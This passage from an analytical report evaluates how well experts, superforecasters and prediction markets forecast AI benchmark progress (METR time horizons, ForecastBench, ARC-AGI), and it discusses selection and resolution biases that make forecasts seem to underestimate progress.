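But the score comes from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, but together had solved three different ones, so the field as a whole had gained less than the scores suggest. Luck also matters on such a small test. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. With ten independent attempts by such models, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 40%. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged the models' ability less than the effect of the rule for resolving the question, under which one lucky result is enough.

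The panel also underestimated progress on METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the record was 1.5 hours when it began. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year.

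The experts' figure could still prove right only if progress nearly stopped. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours would reach 3.5 hours in about five weeks and 8 hours in about nine months. The median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. However, METR had few long tasks for measuring such horizons, so even the Mythos figure is uncertain.

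On these questions, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's overall importance by 2040 more than the experts had.

### Disputes over summaries of the panel

The LEAP survey asked what percentage of its panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An early report presented the answer for the "rapid" scenario, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer, as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that these are different. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, even if she is equally certain that the scenario won't happen. The institute corrected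 the wording.

Good Judgment, a company that sells its superforecasters' forecasts, objected to another summary. The institute had called superforecasters the most "bullish" group about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the human record on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replies that many of the same people doubted that beating the record would mean much. The human baseline comes from 2024 and covers different questions. Many of the newer questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps an AI system more than judgement does. With several systems tested every two weeks, one might also beat the record by luck.

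These objections to the word are fair, but they don't change the dates. Good Judgment also has an interest in showing that people still forecast better than machines. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system on questions from prediction markets, and describes the AI's error rate as 50% larger. But Brier scores are squared errors, and their square roots show a typical error about 23% larger. The company's warning about luck has better support, since four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 and only one was still above it in April.

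### Predictions about ARC-AGI

Few people forecast ARC-AGI scores with both a date and a probability, and Chollet's best-known prediction has neither. In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the best language models would not saturate ARC-AGI-1 within a year. Chollet called this an empirical question but doubted that scaling up language models would be enough. Mike Knoop, his co-founder at ARC Prize, said he had at first expected models to solve the test but had come to think it measured something different.

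OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December. Chollet's defenders say he was right because o3 was more than a scaled-up language model. A critic could answer that he had made the missing ideas seem much further away than they were. Nobody can settle this with a score, because he set no date and did not define what would count as scaling alone.

Forecasting platforms recorded more precise predictions, though often from very few people. Only four forecasters answered Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024). Their median forecast was July 2026, with an even chance that the date would fall between June 2025 and March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, more than a year and a half before the median. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* had eleven forecasters, and two weeks after o3's result it was still open, with a median of July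 2025.

Whether 85% had been reached depended on the rules. Ryan Greenblatt, whose program search had raised GPT-4o's score, ran a market on when a system would reach 85% on the public tasks within a cost limit. As a trader points out in Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, o3 had passed 85% but at far too high a cost, and its cheaper run scored 83%. Another trader lost money by betting before reading the small print. (Manifold uses play money.)

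The contest's Grand Prize required 85% on the private tasks under even stricter limits. On 16 December 2024, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* gave a 49% chance of this. Four days later, OpenAI announced a score above 85% on the semi-private tasks, but nobody claimed the prize in 2025. The Manifold forecast therefore leaned too optimistic about the prize, although another forecast from the same few days had expected the ability itself to take longer than it did. The contest had also switched to ARC-AGI-2, which made the original target nearly impossible to meet.

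Two crowds forecast whether the winning score in the 2025 contest would be at least 30%. Good Judgment Open's crowd put the chance at about 32% as the contest closed. Manifold's crowd, in *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, put it at about 73%, with an expected winning score of 41.5%. The winning score was 24%, so the squared errors were 0.10 and 0.53 respectively. But Manifold's figure comes from an undated copy of the page and may be months older than Good Judgment Open's, and late forecasters could see how the entrants were doing. By 24 November, after entries had closed, the probability in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* was down to 9%.

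ARC-AGI-3 surprised people in the other direction. On 1 May 2026, the Manifold market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* gave a 16% chance that a model would match ARC Prize's human baseline, a total score of 100%, during the year. One of the 75 traders put the chance below 1%. Some traders had earlier offered to bet against this outcome at probabilities of 60% and 66%.

The traders' main argument was that, to score 100% under the launch rules, a model would have to match the baseline on every level of every game. One trader had finished a game in 469 actions, compared with a baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because he was slower on a couple of levels and the rules gave no extra credit for the others. In April, ARC Prize changed the rules so that a very efficient level could make up for a weaker one. This removed much of the obstacle, and one trader who had bet against the event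 sold his position as a result. GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November, which gives a forecast of 16% a squared error of 0.71.

A less demanding question produced a better forecast. On 17 June, traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of a 50% score at 15% before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September, less than four months before the market's median date. The 26 traders did much better than the trend line through the spring records, which projected a score of about 2% in September. Unlike the trend line, their forecast could draw on how quickly models had improved on the earlier ARC tests. In another Manifold market, on which company would reach 50% first, traders gave OpenAI, the eventual winner, a 32% chance at the beginning of May.

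ARC Prize had expected humans to keep their lead in action efficiency. To its credit, it reported that this expectation did not hold for Astra, although it still held for brute-force search. The expectation had no deadline or probability, so it cannot be used to judge anyone's calibration.

In June 2026, traders in Manifold's still unresolved market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* gave a 45% chance that an open system would reach 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 within the contest's budget.

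### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high. In the 2021 contest, three of four benchmarks rose faster than expected, as did all the AI results in the table from the 2022 tournament. The expert panel underestimated progress again in 2025 and 2026. The AI Digest survey was more mixed, with two clear underestimates, one overestimate and two close forecasts. The 2025 ARC contest markets overestimated progress.

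The choice of questions explains some of this pattern. People run contests on tests that models still fail, and a low score has much more room to rise than to fall. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters predicted 12.7%. Since a record cannot go down, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Averaging such errors would make even an unbiased forecaster seem to underestimate progress. Checking where results fall within the forecast percentiles avoids this problem, because a good forecaster's median should be too low about half the time, whatever the starting score. By that measure, the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were still too low.

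A second bias arises because milestones that arrive early are resolved first. Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones in 2027, and five arrive in 2025 and five in 2029. Anyone who checks in 2026 will see only the five that came early. The Metaculus question about 85% on ARC is subject to this bias, and so are reports that a model has overtaken a forecast before its deadline, since a forecast that was too high draws no attention until the deadline passes. Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey avoid the bias because they asked for scores on a fixed date, so their results deserve more weight.

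The errors in the AI Digest survey were much smaller than those in Steinhardt's contest, but this doesn't show that people have become better at forecasting since 2021, because different people answered. The survey attracted readers who expected rapid progress, while LEAP's broader panel forecast slow progress only months later. The tests were also at different stages, and scores on most of those in the survey had already begun to climb.

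The opposite claim, that forecasts overestimate how fast AI's wider effects will arrive, has less support. Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. In the AI Digest survey, public concern rose much less than forecasters expected, which fits Patel's rule. But revenue was almost twice what even people who expected rapid progress had forecast, and Epoch AI treats this as a possible exception. It is a large exception because the survey had only two questions about wider effects, apart from OpenAI's risk levels.

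A good record of forecasting benchmarks also doesn't show whose broader views to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
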